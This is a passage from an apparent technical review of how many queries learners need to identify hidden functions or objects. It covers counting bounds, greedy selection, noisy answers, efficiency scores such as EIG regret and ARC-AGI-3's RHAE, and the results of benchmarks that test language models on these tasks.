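Reading the digits in groups of three from the right, 003 gives the constant 3 and 002 gives the coefficient 2. The next group, 991, is too large to be a coefficient, so it must be −9 plus 1,000 borrowed from the group to its left. Undoing the borrowing changes the 5 in that group to a 6. The same method works in one query for 3a − 10b + 5c, for which Wu and colleagues give a minimum of three. The input a = 1, b = 1,000, c = 1,000,000 returns 4,990,003, which contains all three coefficients.

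Without a limit on the size of the whole-number coefficients, infinitely many cubics would match the outputs at any three whole-number inputs.

Four queries can also be too few. A system that hasn't been told the form of the function can't confirm it from four values, since some polynomial of degree three or less always fits them. It might trust the fit because the coefficients come out as small whole numbers, but if it had assumed that from the start, one query would have been enough. The model's four queries are impressive, but they are optimal only if the system knows that the degree is at most three and assumes nothing about the coefficients.

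Some of ORACLE's estimates are too high because they are based on too little information per answer. One hidden system is a projectile under known gravity, with an unknown starting position and velocity in two dimensions. Yin and colleagues count four unknowns and estimate three to four queries. However, each query returns both coordinates of the object at a chosen time, so two queries give the four equations needed to find the unknowns.

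The size of a query matters as well. A substitution cipher replaces each letter with another, and one text containing the whole alphabet reveals the whole cipher. A system that submits single letters may need 25 queries for a 26-letter alphabet. Whether this is wasteful depends on the resources each query uses. Hayashi, Matsumoto and colleagues add up the lengths of the queries instead of counting them in *Uniform Characterizations of Polynomial-query Learnabilities*, and the two approaches are nearly equal by that measure.

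### How good is greedy selection?

The best complete strategy is so hard to find that most methods select queries greedily, one step at a time. When answers are yes/no and the remaining hypotheses are equally likely, the greedy choice is the query that splits those hypotheses most evenly.

This choice comes with a guarantee. If the query complexity is Q, the removal argument above implies that some query is sure to remove at least (N − 1)/Q hypotheses, and the greedy query removes at least as many. The same holds for whatever set of hypotheses remains later. The number of wrong hypotheses left after T queries is therefore at most

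$$(N-1)\left(1 - \frac{1}{Q}\right)^T$$

This falls below 1 by the time T reaches Q ln(N − 1), and then only the target remains. So in the worst case, greedy selection needs at most about ln N times as many queries as the best strategy. Bshouty reports that no fast method can guarantee a substantially better factor for every class unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Dasgupta proved a similar result for the average number of queries. Greedy selection uses, on average, at most 4 ln(1/p) times as many queries as the best possible strategy, where p is the smallest prior probability of any hypothesis. For 16 equally likely hypotheses the factor is about 11, so the guarantee is weak for small classes.

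The computer scientists Daniel Golovin and Andreas Krause derived guarantees of this kind from a property they named adaptive submodularity, a form of diminishing returns in which the expected benefit of a query never grows as other answers come in. The total prior probability of the hypotheses ruled out has this property, but information gain does not. For the single-point functions, for example, a query's EIG rises from 0.34 bits at the start to 1 bit when two candidates remain. With exact yes/no answers, the query with the most even split scores highest on both measures, so the guarantee also covers greedy selection by EIG. With more possible answers, the two measures can favour different queries.

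*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) uses greedy EIG to identify computer programs and proves an upper bound on the average number of queries needed. A query whose most likely answer has probability q always yields at least −log₂ q bits. If every round offers a query that always yields at least γ bits, the average number of queries is at most the entropy of the prior divided by γ. For the thresholds, γ is 1 and the bound is 4, which equals the true average. For the single-point functions, γ is only 0.093 and the bound is 43, about five times the true average.

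A small example shows how greedy selection can lose to planning. An object is in one of nine cells, all equally likely, and the system may ask for its row, its column or its region:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | A | A | B |
| Row 2 | C | A | B |
| Row 3 | C | D | D |

Asking for the region has an EIG of 1.97 bits, while asking for the row or the column has 1.58 bits, so greedy selection starts with the region. If the answer is B, C or D, one more query finds the object. But in region A, two of the three cells share a row and two share a column, so the system may need a third query. Greedy selection therefore averages 2.22 queries, while asking for the row and then the column always takes two. The first query of this better plan has an EIG regret of 0.39 bits, so by that measure it would look worse than the greedy one.

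### When answers can be wrong

If each answer independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, no number of queries brings certainty, and the minimum depends on the success rate required. A yes/no query then has an EIG of at most 0.53 bits. Suppose the system must identify the right one of 16 equally likely thresholds 95% of the time. Fano's inequality, a standard result relating error rates to entropy, implies that it can have at most 0.48 bits of uncertainty left on average. It starts with 4 bits, so it must gain at least 3.52 bits, which takes at least seven queries.

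Repeating each query and taking the majority answer can correct for wrong answers, but it takes many more queries. Asking each of the four halving queries three times takes 12 queries and succeeds 89% of the time. Asking each five times takes 20 and succeeds 97% of the time. Updating the probabilities after every answer and using them to choose the next query is more efficient. Repetition doesn't help if the environment gives the same wrong answer each time.

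Certainty is possible again if the number of wrong answers has a known limit. Suppose at most one of T yes/no answers is wrong. Each hypothesis can then produce T + 1 sequences of answers, one without an error and one for each position where the error might fall. Two hypotheses must never produce the same sequence, so

$$N(T + 1) \le 2^T$$

For 16 hypotheses, the smallest T that satisfies this is 7, since 16 × 8 = 2⁷. Seven queries are enough if the system can choose any set and ask whether the target is in it, because it can base its questions on the Hamming code, an error-correcting code. With the threshold function, the system can only ask "is t at most x?", so it may need more than seven queries.

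ORACLE has a puzzle of this kind, with 100 coins, one of them heavy, and a balance that gives at most one false answer in ten weighings. Yin and colleagues calculate a minimum of about 10 to 11 weighings, but their formula leaves out the case in which the balance never gives a false answer. Ten weighings can't be enough once that case is included, because the puzzle then requires 100 × 11 = 1,100 different sequences of answers and ten weighings can produce only 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Both calculations assume two possible answers per weighing. If the balance can also report equal weights, the counting bound drops to 7.

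### Hypotheses that no query can tell apart

No number of queries can distinguish two hypotheses that give the same answer to every permitted query. Suppose the system may ask the threshold function only about even values of x. Then t = 9 and t = 10 always give the same answers, as do the two values in each of seven other pairs. Three queries identify the right pair, but no further query can determine which of its two values is correct. The counting bound should therefore use 8, the number of distinguishable groups.

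Using the number of descriptions instead can make the bound too high. For hidden circuits with four inputs and eight gates, Yin and colleagues estimate about 10¹² possibilities. Each query reveals the output of all eight gates, so they conclude that at least five queries are necessary. Their formula gives about 4.4 × 10¹³, which would raise the bound to six. But the formula counts wiring diagrams, and different diagrams can behave identically. For example, if one gate computes "x₁ and x₂", a second "and" gate has the same output whether it combines x₁ with x₂ or x₁ with the first gate. There are fewer distinguishable circuits than the formula counts, so neither five nor six is an established minimum.

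Computer programs cannot in general be sorted into these groups, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they always agree. Chan and Cotterell instead draw a random sample of n inputs and treat programs that agree on the whole sample as equivalent. Their system chooses its queries from the same sample, so each answer either keeps or removes an entire group.

The program it returns may still be wrong on other inputs, even if it belongs to the right group. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of sample, every program f in the target's group has an error rate of at most

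$$\frac{\ln(1/p(f)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

where p(f) is its prior probability. For a program with a prior probability of one in a thousand, a sample of 100 inputs and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 10%. A sample of 1,000 inputs lowers it to about 1%, but it can also split the programs into more groups, which may take more queries to tell apart.

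## How is a record of queries turned into an efficiency score?

A run leaves a record of the queries, the answers and the system's final claim about the target. Researchers reduce such records to a score in several ways, and the scores can disagree about which run was best. Suppose the hidden threshold is t = 6, answers are exact and the budget is 20 queries. The theoretical minimum is 4 queries, as before, and people who have never seen the task typically need 6. Three invented runs show how the scores differ:

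- In the scanning run, the system asks about x = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The answer first changes to 1 at x = 6, so the system names t = 6 after 6 queries.
- In the repeating run, the system halves the candidates with x = 8, 4, 6 and 5 but asks each question three times. It names t = 6 after 12 queries.
- In the failed run, the system asks about x = 8, 4, 6 and 5, which is enough to settle t, but misreads the last answer. It repeats old queries until the budget runs out and names t = 5.

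| Score | Scanning run | Repeating run | Failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success within 20 queries | yes | yes | no |
| Success within 10 queries | yes | no | no |
| Queries to success | 6 | 12 | none |
| ORACLE's ratio | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Realised bits per query | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Mean EIG regret, in bits (lower is better) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0 |
| RHAE for one level | 100% | 25% | 0% |

Mean EIG regret puts the failed run first and the scanning run last, the reverse of the order by queries to success.

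### Successes and query counts

Success within a budget is the share of runs that identify the target within the allowed number of queries. This score is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on the budget. With 20 queries, the scanning and repeating runs both succeed. With 10, only the scanning run does, and with 5, none does. Yin and colleagues use 20@2 to mean 20 queries and two attempts at each test question. Their main comparison is between 10@1 and 20@2, so an increase in accuracy may come from the extra attempt as well as the extra queries.

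The number of queries to success depends on both what the system asks and when it commits to an answer. In the repeating run, the answers were enough to determine t by the tenth query, two queries before the system named it. An evaluator can record both numbers.

The curve of success against queries shows the share of runs that have succeeded after each number of queries. For the three runs, this share is zero up to 5 queries, one third from 6 to 11 and two thirds from 12 to 20. The curve covers every query budget. If the curves of two systems cross, neither system is more efficient at all budgets, which a single number would not show.

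Drawing the curve requires testing the agent at several points. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of ten simulated scientific settings, tests an agent's predictions after 0, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 experiments. Such tests must not give the agent new information about the environment. In ORACLE, the model is told whether each test answer was right, so the test questions act as extra queries that aren't counted.

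### Unfinished runs

The failed run has no number of queries to success, so the average depends on how that run is counted. Leaving it out gives an average of 9 queries, but this improves a system's score when it fails on the hardest targets. Counting it as 20 gives 12.7, which is the correct average for queries used with a limit of 20 and equals the area above the success curve up to 20 queries. However, 12.7 underestimates the average number of queries needed to succeed, because the failed run would have taken more than 20 if it had ever succeeded.

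*Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira, 2026) averages the number of questions over all games, won or lost. Models could ask up to 30 yes/no questions to identify one of 40 cities. One model averaged 29.6 questions and won 8% of its games, so its average mostly reflects the 30-question limit.

The median avoids the problem as long as more than half of the runs succeed. Here it is 12, however long the failed run would have taken. Statisticians call a run that stops before succeeding "censored", and survival analysis can estimate the success curve even when runs stop at different points. The usual methods assume that the reason for stopping is unrelated to when the run would have succeeded. This holds when a run hits a fixed budget, but not when the system gives up.

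Other scores give every failure a zero. This keeps failures in the average, but a system that narrowed 16 possible thresholds to two then scores the same as one that learned nothing. An evaluator should therefore report the success rate separately, and say whether each failed run gave a wrong answer, ran out of budget or hit a technical fault.

### ORACLE's ratio

Yin and colleagues define an efficiency ratio that compares the queries used with the theoretical minimum:

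$$\eta = \frac{T^*}{T_{\mathrm{used}}} \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{success}]$$

T* is the minimum, and the last factor is 1 if the model answers every test question correctly and 0 otherwise. The ratio makes sense only if the model can stop when it is ready. In ORACLE it can't, because testing begins after a fixed number of turns. With a budget of 10 turns, a model that solves a Caesar cipher (which shifts every letter by the same amount) with its first query still scores 1/10. For any given task, the ratio can only be zero or T*/10, so it adds no information beyond the success rate. The paper's comparison with people has the same flaw, because it lists the turns people used beside the budget models received.

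Estimates of the minimum number of queries can also make the score unreliable. Yin and colleagues estimate the minimum for one circuit at 6 to 9 queries, so a success in 10 turns could score from 0.6 to 0.9. For a harder circuit, they estimate 11 to 14, which exceeds the budget of 10, so any success within the budget would score above 1.

Even with a correct minimum and free stopping, the ratio can exceed 1, because T* is the minimum for the worst case and a single run can be lucky. If t were 1, scanning would find it with one query and score 4. Scanning's average score over all 16 thresholds is 0.85, even though it needs 8.4 queries on average and halving needs only 4. Dividing the minimum by scanning's average number of queries gives a fairer score of 0.47.

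### Bits gained per query

Realised bits per query is the total fall in entropy divided by the number of queries. Each query starts from the entropy that the previous one left, so the gains add up to the starting entropy minus the final entropy. If the answers are exact and the N hypotheses are equally likely at the start, every run that ends with one hypothesis gains log₂ N bits. The scanning and repeating runs both gain 4 bits, so their bits per query depend only on their query counts.

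The results of Pedrozo and colleagues show this. Every model and setting that won all its games gained log₂ 40 = 5.32 bits in total, although average game length ranged from 7.1 to 9.6 questions. The setting that won 8% of its games still gained 4.95 bits. Another gained the full 5.32 bits but won only 94% of its games, which suggests that in some games, as in the failed run, the model received enough answers to identify the city but never guessed it correctly.

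A single query can have a high gain by luck. In the scanning run, 11 thresholds remained before the last query, and the answer removed 10 of them, a gain of 3.46 bits. The same query would have gained only 0.14 bits if t had been higher.

The score also depends on how runs are averaged. Averaging the rates of the two successful runs, 0.67 and 0.33, gives 0.50 bits per query, but dividing their total gain of 8 bits by their total of 18 queries gives 0.44. The first method gives short runs more weight. Pedrozo and colleagues probably used it, since they report 0.64 bits per question for a model that gained 5.32 bits in an average of 9.33 questions. The second method would give 0.57.

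### EIG regret

EIG regret removes the luck by judging a query before its answer is known. For the nth query it is

$$r_n = \max_x \mathrm{EIG}_n(x) - \mathrm{EIG}_n(x_n)$$

where the EIG is calculated from the answers so far. In the scanning run, the first query, x = 1, has the regret of 0.66 bits found earlier. In the repeating run, half of the queries have no regret and the other half have a regret of 1 bit, because they repeat a question while t is still uncertain.

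The repeating run has the lower average regret, at 0.50 bits against 0.61, but the scanning run has the lower total, at 3.7 bits against 6. The failed run has zero regret. Its first four queries were the best available, and no query after them could have provided any information, so the 16 wasted queries added no regret. Regret therefore doesn't measure whether a system understood the answers or stopped in time. It also compares each query with the greedy choice, so a query that belongs to a better long-term plan can have positive regret, as in the nine-cell example.

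The highest possible EIG is often unknown, so Gandhi and colleagues use the highest EIG among 100 random experiments. A hundred random designs have a 63% chance of including one of the best 1%, but only about a 10% chance of including one of the best 0.1%. If good designs are rare, an agent can miss them and still have low regret, or find one and have negative regret.

The reference can also be too high. BoxingGym estimates EIG by nested Monte Carlo, and the largest of 100 noisy estimates tends to be an overestimate. If all 100 designs were equally good and the errors were independent and normally distributed, the largest estimate would be about 2.5 standard errors too high. An evaluator can reduce this bias by re-estimating the top design's EIG with fresh samples. They can also improve the reference by searching for good designs instead of drawing them at random.

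### Relative human action efficiency

When nobody can calculate a minimum, people can provide the reference. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player must discover. Its score is relative human action efficiency (RHAE). In the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score of level l in a game is

$$S_l = \left(\min\left\{\frac{h_l}{a_l},\ 1.15\right\}\right)^2$$

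where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the AI system took. An unfinished level scores zero. For a game with n levels, of which the system completes the first k, the score is

$$E = \min\left\{\frac{1 + 2 + \cdots + k}{1 + 2 + \cdots + n},\ \frac{1 \cdot S_1 + 2 \cdot S_2 + \cdots + n \cdot S_n}{1 + 2 + \cdots + n}\right\}$$

Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. The first term limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

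If the three invented runs were levels 1, 2 and 3 of a game, the level scores would be 1, 0.25 and 0. The game score would be (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0)/6, or 25%. Because of squaring, the successful run that took twice as many queries as the other scores only a quarter as much. The *ARC-AGI-3* report defends squaring as a way to separate near-human play from much less efficient play. Squaring also makes a score hard to interpret. In a six-level game, a system that finishes every level with twice the human number of actions scores 25%, while one that matches people on the first three levels and completes no more scores 29%.

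RHAE measures more than active elicitation because it also counts the actions needed to win a level once the player understands it. Suppose an informed player needs 20 actions and the human baseline is 30. A system that uses 5 extra actions to explore gets the maximum level score, while one that uses 20 extra actions gets 56%, so a fourfold difference in exploration produces only a roughly twofold difference in score. The foundation also estimates how many actions an informed player needs. Subtracting that number from both the system's count and the human baseline would isolate the actions used for learning more directly.

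To save money, the foundation stops a system that uses five times the human baseline on a level. The report calls the effect on scores negligible because a level completed that slowly would earn at most 4%, but a system stopped on one level never reaches the next. A system that took six times the human baseline on the first of five levels and matched the baseline on the rest would score 93.5% without the limit and zero with it.

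The choice of reference matters as much as the formula. *Witness* (2026), a benchmark of interactive puzzles, also compares action counts with the optimal solution. With a reference of 4 instead of 6, the two successful invented runs would score 44% and 11%. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) sets the reference for a group of mazes at 70% of the step limit, which it describes as a pragmatic threshold, not a human baseline. It also caps scores at 100%. With a step limit of 20, the reference would be 14, and both runs would score 100%.

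### Which human, and which cap?

Accounts of RHAE give different baselines because the rule changed. At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder reported. On 14 April 2026, ARC Prize replaced this with the median player on each level. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in at least one level, players could rule out the shortest solution by making an early choice without enough information, so the old baseline partly rewarded luck.

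ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* now sets the baseline for a level at the upper median number of actions among the people who complete it, which is third place if four or five people do. Because people who don't complete the level are excluded, the baseline is stricter than the typical participant's performance. In one public game, two of the 12 players finished, so the baseline for the last level is the higher of their two action counts. With two or three finishers, the old and new rules give the same baseline.

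The cap on a level's score rose from 100% to 115% on the same day. Under the old cap, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one could not reach 100% for the game. Now a score above 100% on one level can make up for a weaker score on another, but the maximum for a whole game is still 100%.

The formula in the technical report doesn't quite match this rule. It caps the ratio before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.15² = 132%, although the report's text gives a maximum of 115%. ARC Prize's methodology page squares first and then applies the cap, as do *VISTA* (2026) and *Workspace Optimization* (2026) in their descriptions of the official scorer. The correct level score is therefore

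$$S_l = \min\left\{\left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2,\ 1.15\right\}$$

A system reaches this cap with about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and using even fewer does not raise its score. *VISTA* also reports total actions to distinguish runs with equal scores.

Scores from before and after the change are not directly comparable. *Workspace Optimization* found that the baselines of 15 republished games rose by 11.3% in total. On a level where the baseline rose by that much, the same number of actions would score about 24% higher, as long as the score stayed below the cap. *OPINE-World* (2026) found both caps in use on public scorecards, so anyone comparing scores needs to know which version produced each one.

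### Queries of unequal cost

All of these scores treat queries as equally expensive. Suppose instead that t is the load at which a part breaks, that a test which breaks the part costs 10 units, and that any other test costs 1. The scanning run breaks one part and costs 15 units. Halving with x = 8, 4, 6 and 5 breaks two parts and costs 22. Over all 16 thresholds, scanning costs 16.9 units on average and halving costs 22, so scanning is the better strategy here even though it uses more queries.

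Dividing a query's EIG by its expected cost partly accounts for this. The query x = 3 yields the most, 0.26 bits per unit of cost, compared with 0.22 for x = 1 and 0.18 for x = 8. The rule is still greedy, and it requires the evaluator to put all costs on one scale.

The technical report for ARC-AGI-3 acknowledges that time, computation and risk are also resources, but it deliberately measures only actions. Restarting a level counts as an action, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes, but reasoning and tool calls do not. A system can therefore use fewer actions by computing more. For example, the agent in *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes a program that imitates the game and searches for plans inside it, which uses no actions. For another set of games, *Schema* also reports lives lost and the cost of the model's tokens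 (the units of text it reads and writes). Reporting these figures separately lets readers decide how much weight to give each resource.

### Confidence intervals

A system that identifies 8 of 10 targets has a success rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 94%. With 80 of 100, it runs from 71% to 87%. These intervals assume that results are independent, but the results of several questions about the same target are not. In ORACLE, each cipher comes with eight test texts, and a model that works out the cipher may get all eight right, so an interval that treats every text as a separate trial will usually be too narrow. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark lacks a statistical analysis.

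The evaluator should average the results for each target, then calculate the interval across targets. Pedrozo and colleagues run three games for each city and give standard errors over the 40 cities. For skewed scores such as RHAE, the evaluator should use a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the targets with replacement and recalculates the score each time. Repeating runs on the same few games shows how much a system's play varies, but not how well it would do on other games.

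Gandhi and colleagues give standard errors over five runs. With so few runs, a 95% interval extends about 2.8 standard errors on either side of the mean, compared with about 2 for large samples. To compare two systems, it is better to calculate the difference between their scores on each target and then an interval for the average difference, since this removes variation in target difficulty.

A human baseline adds uncertainty to the score because it may be based on only a few players. Squaring roughly doubles a small relative error, so if the baseline is 10% too high, a level score below the cap is 21% too high. Testing the AI system more often doesn't correct this error.

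## How efficiently do language models identify a hidden function, rule or object?

Scores for identifying hidden functions rose quickly during 2025. In July and August, the best model on ORACLE, OpenAI's o3, answered about 40% of the test questions correctly in most hard environments. A few months later, Gemini 3 Pro identified 92.5% of the functions in BBQ-Bench. The two benchmarks differ too much to compare directly, but Wu and colleagues also found rapid gains within BBQ-Bench across models released over about six months. There is weaker evidence that models need few queries to find their targets.

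### How often models find the target

ORACLE has six kinds of hidden system: algorithms whose variables the model can inspect at chosen points, Boolean circuits, mechanical systems, ciphers, puzzles with a secret answer, and opponents who follow a set strategy in a simple game. Its designers rated 51 of the 96 environments easy and 45 hard. Yin and colleagues gave 32 models a short entrance test and ran the full benchmark on the 19 that scored above 80%, so the full results cover only models that did well on that test. With ten queries, o3 came first on five of the six kinds of system. It scored over 70% on most easy environments.

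Students of mathematics, physics and computer science from leading universities tried some of the same environments. The table compares their accuracy with that of the best model in summer 2025, at ten queries and one attempt per test question.

| Hidden system | People, easy | Best model, easy | People, hard | Best model, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 96% | 78% | 3% | 53% |
| Circuits | 67% | 70% | 67% | 47% |
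| Mechanical systems | 100% | 62% | 100% | 27% |
| Ciphers | 100% | 64% | 67% | 0% |
| Puzzles | 100% | 83% | 100% | 36% |
| Game opponents | 88% | 79% | 65% | 35% |

People did better than the models in ten of the twelve comparisons, but seven of the twelve are based on only two to five environments each. The gap on mechanical systems may also have little to do with the choice of queries, because Yin and colleagues attribute the models' weak results there mainly to poor calculation.

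In BBQ-Bench, a benchmark from late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored highest of the ten models, and both beat a group of 12 first-year MIT undergraduates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored below the students. Ten of the benchmark's functions take numbers and ten take strings of letters. The models could run Python code, and they kept notes of up to 300 words between rounds.

The comparison with the students is rough because the students had to describe the rule in words, while the models had to predict outputs. Most models also made few attempts. Gemini 3 Pro made four at each function and succeeded in 74 of 80 (92.5%), while GPT-5.1 made only two at each. The error bars on the published chart are 50% confidence intervals, about a third as wide as the usual 95% intervals.

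On BBQ-Bench, Gemini 3 Pro needed half as many queries as the next-best model to solve 60% of the tasks. Some models' success curves cross. GPT-4.1, for example, was ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash for the first half of the queries and behind it afterwards. Most curves flatten over time, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a sign that later queries help less. But a curve would also flatten if the model had a 10% chance of solving each remaining function in every round, because fewer unsolved functions would be left.

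Models could infer some rules from the test questions. For a function that returns 1 if a string contains "ab", GPT-5.1's leading idea was that repeated letters mattered. It switched to the correct rule after seeing the test inputs, many of which contained "ab", without seeing any of their answers. Wu and colleagues found many other cases like this in their logs, so the scores overstate how much some successes depended on the models' queries. They propose that future versions of the test ask models to state the rule in code or in words.

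### Do models use one answer to choose the next query?

Yin and colleagues used the circuits and ciphers to test whether Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini and o4-mini adapt their queries to earlier answers. They tested each model in two conditions: seeing each answer before choosing the next query, and choosing all ten queries before seeing any answers. A model that adapts its queries should do better in the first condition, but each model's accuracy was nearly the same in both.

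Their queries were also similar. In one circuit with eight inputs, o4-mini mostly switched on one input at a time, in order, whether or not it could see the answers. In one cipher, Gemini 2.5 Pro entered single letters and short words. Both models then scored zero on the test questions. Yin and colleagues concluded that the best models could sometimes plan a fairly efficient strategy but could not use feedback to improve it. No model they tested adapted its strategy well enough to come close to the optimum.

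That finding applies to models available in the summer of 2025, and the experiment only partly supports it. Equal accuracy is evidence against adaptation only if adaptive queries would have produced higher accuracy. For some ciphers they would hardly help, since a single text can reveal the whole cipher. The threshold function would be a better test, because identifying it takes 15 queries if they are fixed in advance and four if they are chosen adaptively.

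The circuit example is stronger evidence of a bad plan. An "and" gate returns 1 only if both of its inputs are on. If the system switches on one input at a time, an "and" gate connected to two different inputs always returns 0, so the system can't tell which inputs the gate is connected to. Yin and colleagues make the same mistake in their appendix, where they recommend this strategy and say it is enough for simple circuits.

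They also conclude that additional queries seldom help much, but their own figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro suggest otherwise. Its accuracy on easy circuits was 30% with 5 queries, 62% with 10 and 88% with 30. On easy ciphers it went from 24% to 31% to 56%. Of the ten combinations of task and difficulty that they tested with both 5 and 30 queries, nine improved. The exception was hard ciphers, where accuracy fell from 11% to 3%. Part of the improvement may come from the second attempt at each test question that models had in the 30-query runs. (The corresponding results for o3 are less reliable, because the paper attributes six of the same figures to o4-mini in another table.)

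Later models show some signs of adaptation. Gemini 3 Pro's switch to binary search in BBQ-Bench, described earlier, is a clear case. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) provides broader evidence. Its benchmark, MT-InfoSeek, has 5,251 problems with missing facts, and the models tested include GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In logic puzzles and simulated gene networks, models often obtained more of the facts they needed when they spread a fixed number of questions over several turns than when they asked them all at once.

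We would expect this if the models used earlier answers to choose later questions. But spreading out the questions also gives a model more chances to reason, which could explain the gain even if the model didn't adapt its questions to the answers. ORACLE avoids this problem by keeping one query per turn and changing only whether the model sees the answers. Nobody appears to have published that comparison for 2026 models.

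### Knowing what is missing

MT-InfoSeek lets researchers check whether a model stopped asking too early. Most of its problems consist of variables connected by rules, with some values missing. In each turn, the model may ask for one value or give its final answer. A problem's difficulty is k, the smallest number of missing values that is always enough to determine the answer.

For example, suppose an animal is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle, and the model may ask whether it has gills, lays eggs or has feathers. No two of these facts always settle the matter, so k is 3. A particular case may need fewer. If the animal has gills, it is the shark, and one question is enough. A turtle requires all three, because each fact rules out a different alternative. (Huang and colleagues use the penguin as their example of a case that needs three, but feathers alone would identify it.)

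The main score is final sufficiency, the share of runs in which the values the model obtained determine the answer, whether or not the model then answers correctly. This is measured separately from correctness because a correct answer may be a guess. Huang and colleagues report that a 30-billion-parameter model answered 60% to 70% of the cases in MediQ, an earlier medical benchmark, from the incomplete information at the start.

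On the logic puzzles, models nearly always recognised that values were missing but underestimated how many. When two were missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. No model chose exactly the right set of values more than 40% of the time when two were missing, or more than 20% when three were, and telling the models how many were missing helped only modestly. The models solved the puzzles when the researchers supplied all the needed values, so their difficulty was deciding what to ask.

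Persistence mattered more as the problems became harder. Across about 14 models, the correlation between the number of turns and final sufficiency rose from 0.19 at k = 1 to 0.66 for the hardest logic puzzles. The correlation between good early questions and final sufficiency fell from 0.60 at k = 1 to −0.05 at k = 3. These correlations are imprecise because there are so few models. The 95% confidence interval for 0.60 would run from about 0.10 to 0.86.

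When a model's first question was irrelevant but its second was useful, it reached sufficiency almost as often as when its first was useful. The difference was at most 5 percentage points for 12 of 14 models. This comparison includes only runs that recovered immediately, so it doesn't measure how often a bad start leads to failure.

*Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also examines which evidence models consider necessary, using a benchmark of games written as short programs. Each game has a hidden state, such as a secret number, and the program answers queries and checks the final answer. The program can also list every legal query with its answer, so the evaluator can assemble all the possible evidence, ask the model which observations are unnecessary, and remove them. This tests the model's judgement of evidence separately from its skill at collecting it.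 The benchmark can present the same game as plain rules or as part of a story, to test whether the wording matters.

### Settling on an answer too early

A model that keeps making queries can still waste them by sticking to one idea. Wu and colleagues read the BBQ-Bench transcripts and found that successful models considered a wide range of hypotheses for longer, while unsuccessful ones often committed to a family of rules that did not include the right one. The GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 cases described earlier are examples.

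They then looked more closely at GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, on the function that shifts each letter by its alphabetical rank. In ten runs of up to 20 queries, it found the rule four times, after 3, 7, 9 and 17 queries. The model also receives a few sample inputs and outputs at the start. Using only these samples, it guessed the rule in 13 of 200 attempts (6.5%).

A run with queries was therefore more likely to succeed than a single guess from the samples. However, a run with 20 queries also gives the model about 20 guesses, one after each round. If the model instead made 20 independent guesses from the samples, each with a 6.5% chance of being right, at least one would be right 74% of the time. The actual runs succeeded 40% of the time. GPT-4.1 would probably have done better by ignoring its queries and making a fresh guess from the samples each time.

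Wu and colleagues tested whether the model's notes caused the problem, since a false belief could carry over from round to round. They ran ten more trials of up to 50 queries without passing on the notes. The model solved one from the samples alone and never solved the other nine. They concluded that the additional data misled the model, which saw patterns in it that didn't hold in general. The result covers only one model and one function, and it is weak evidence about stronger models.

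JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, found a similar benefit from starting again. Their three tasks ask a model to find the best result it can with a limited number of queries:

- In HillSearch, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve that has many moderate peaks and one tall, narrow one.
- In TreeSearch, it explores a branching tree in which some branches start with high rewards but improve little, while others start low and end much higher.
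- In MaxSatSearch, it sets a list of variables to true or false and learns how many hidden conditions it has satisfied. One especially valuable condition depends on variables that affect nothing else, so the model gets no hint that it is getting closer.

The researchers compared the models with simple programs that explore at random for a while, then concentrate on what looks promising. The scores below, published in January 2026, are fractions of the best possible result.

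| Task | Queries | GPT-5 | Simple program |
|---|---|---|---|
| HillSearch | 36 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| HillSearch | 48 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| TreeSearch | 36 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| TreeSearch | 60 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| MaxSatSearch | 36 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| MaxSatSearch | 48 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

In the runs of a small Qwen model that JafariRaviz and colleagues examined in detail, the model often settled near an early peak or followed one branch to its end, whatever the rewards. Splitting the same number of queries among several independent runs and keeping the best result improved performance. The researchers prove that splitting can't beat the best possible single run on these tasks, so the models' single runs must have been far from optimal. Periodically replacing the history with a summary also helped.

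These scores probably understate what GPT-5 could do, because the researchers did not run it in reasoning mode. The size of the effect is unclear, since reasoning lowered the HillSearch score of the smaller GPT-5 mini from 0.85 to 0.61 with 36 queries. The simple programs also suit the environments well. The one for HillSearch spends 80% of its queries on points spread across the whole range, which is a good way to find a narrow peak. Finding the highest point of a curve is also a different goal from identifying the curve, so the study is better evidence that models commit early than that they identify curves poorly.

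### How informative are the questions?

In January 2026, Pedrozo and colleagues reported how small open models from Meta and Alibaba, with up to 30 billion parameters, performed in their city-guessing game. They showed the model which of the 40 cities remained possible in one condition, and only the earlier questions and answers in the other.

When it could see the list, the best model, Qwen3-30B with written reasoning, won every game in an average of 7.1 questions. This is quite efficient, since the best possible average is 5.8 if the final question has to name the city. The version without written reasoning needed slightly more questions, averaging 8.0.

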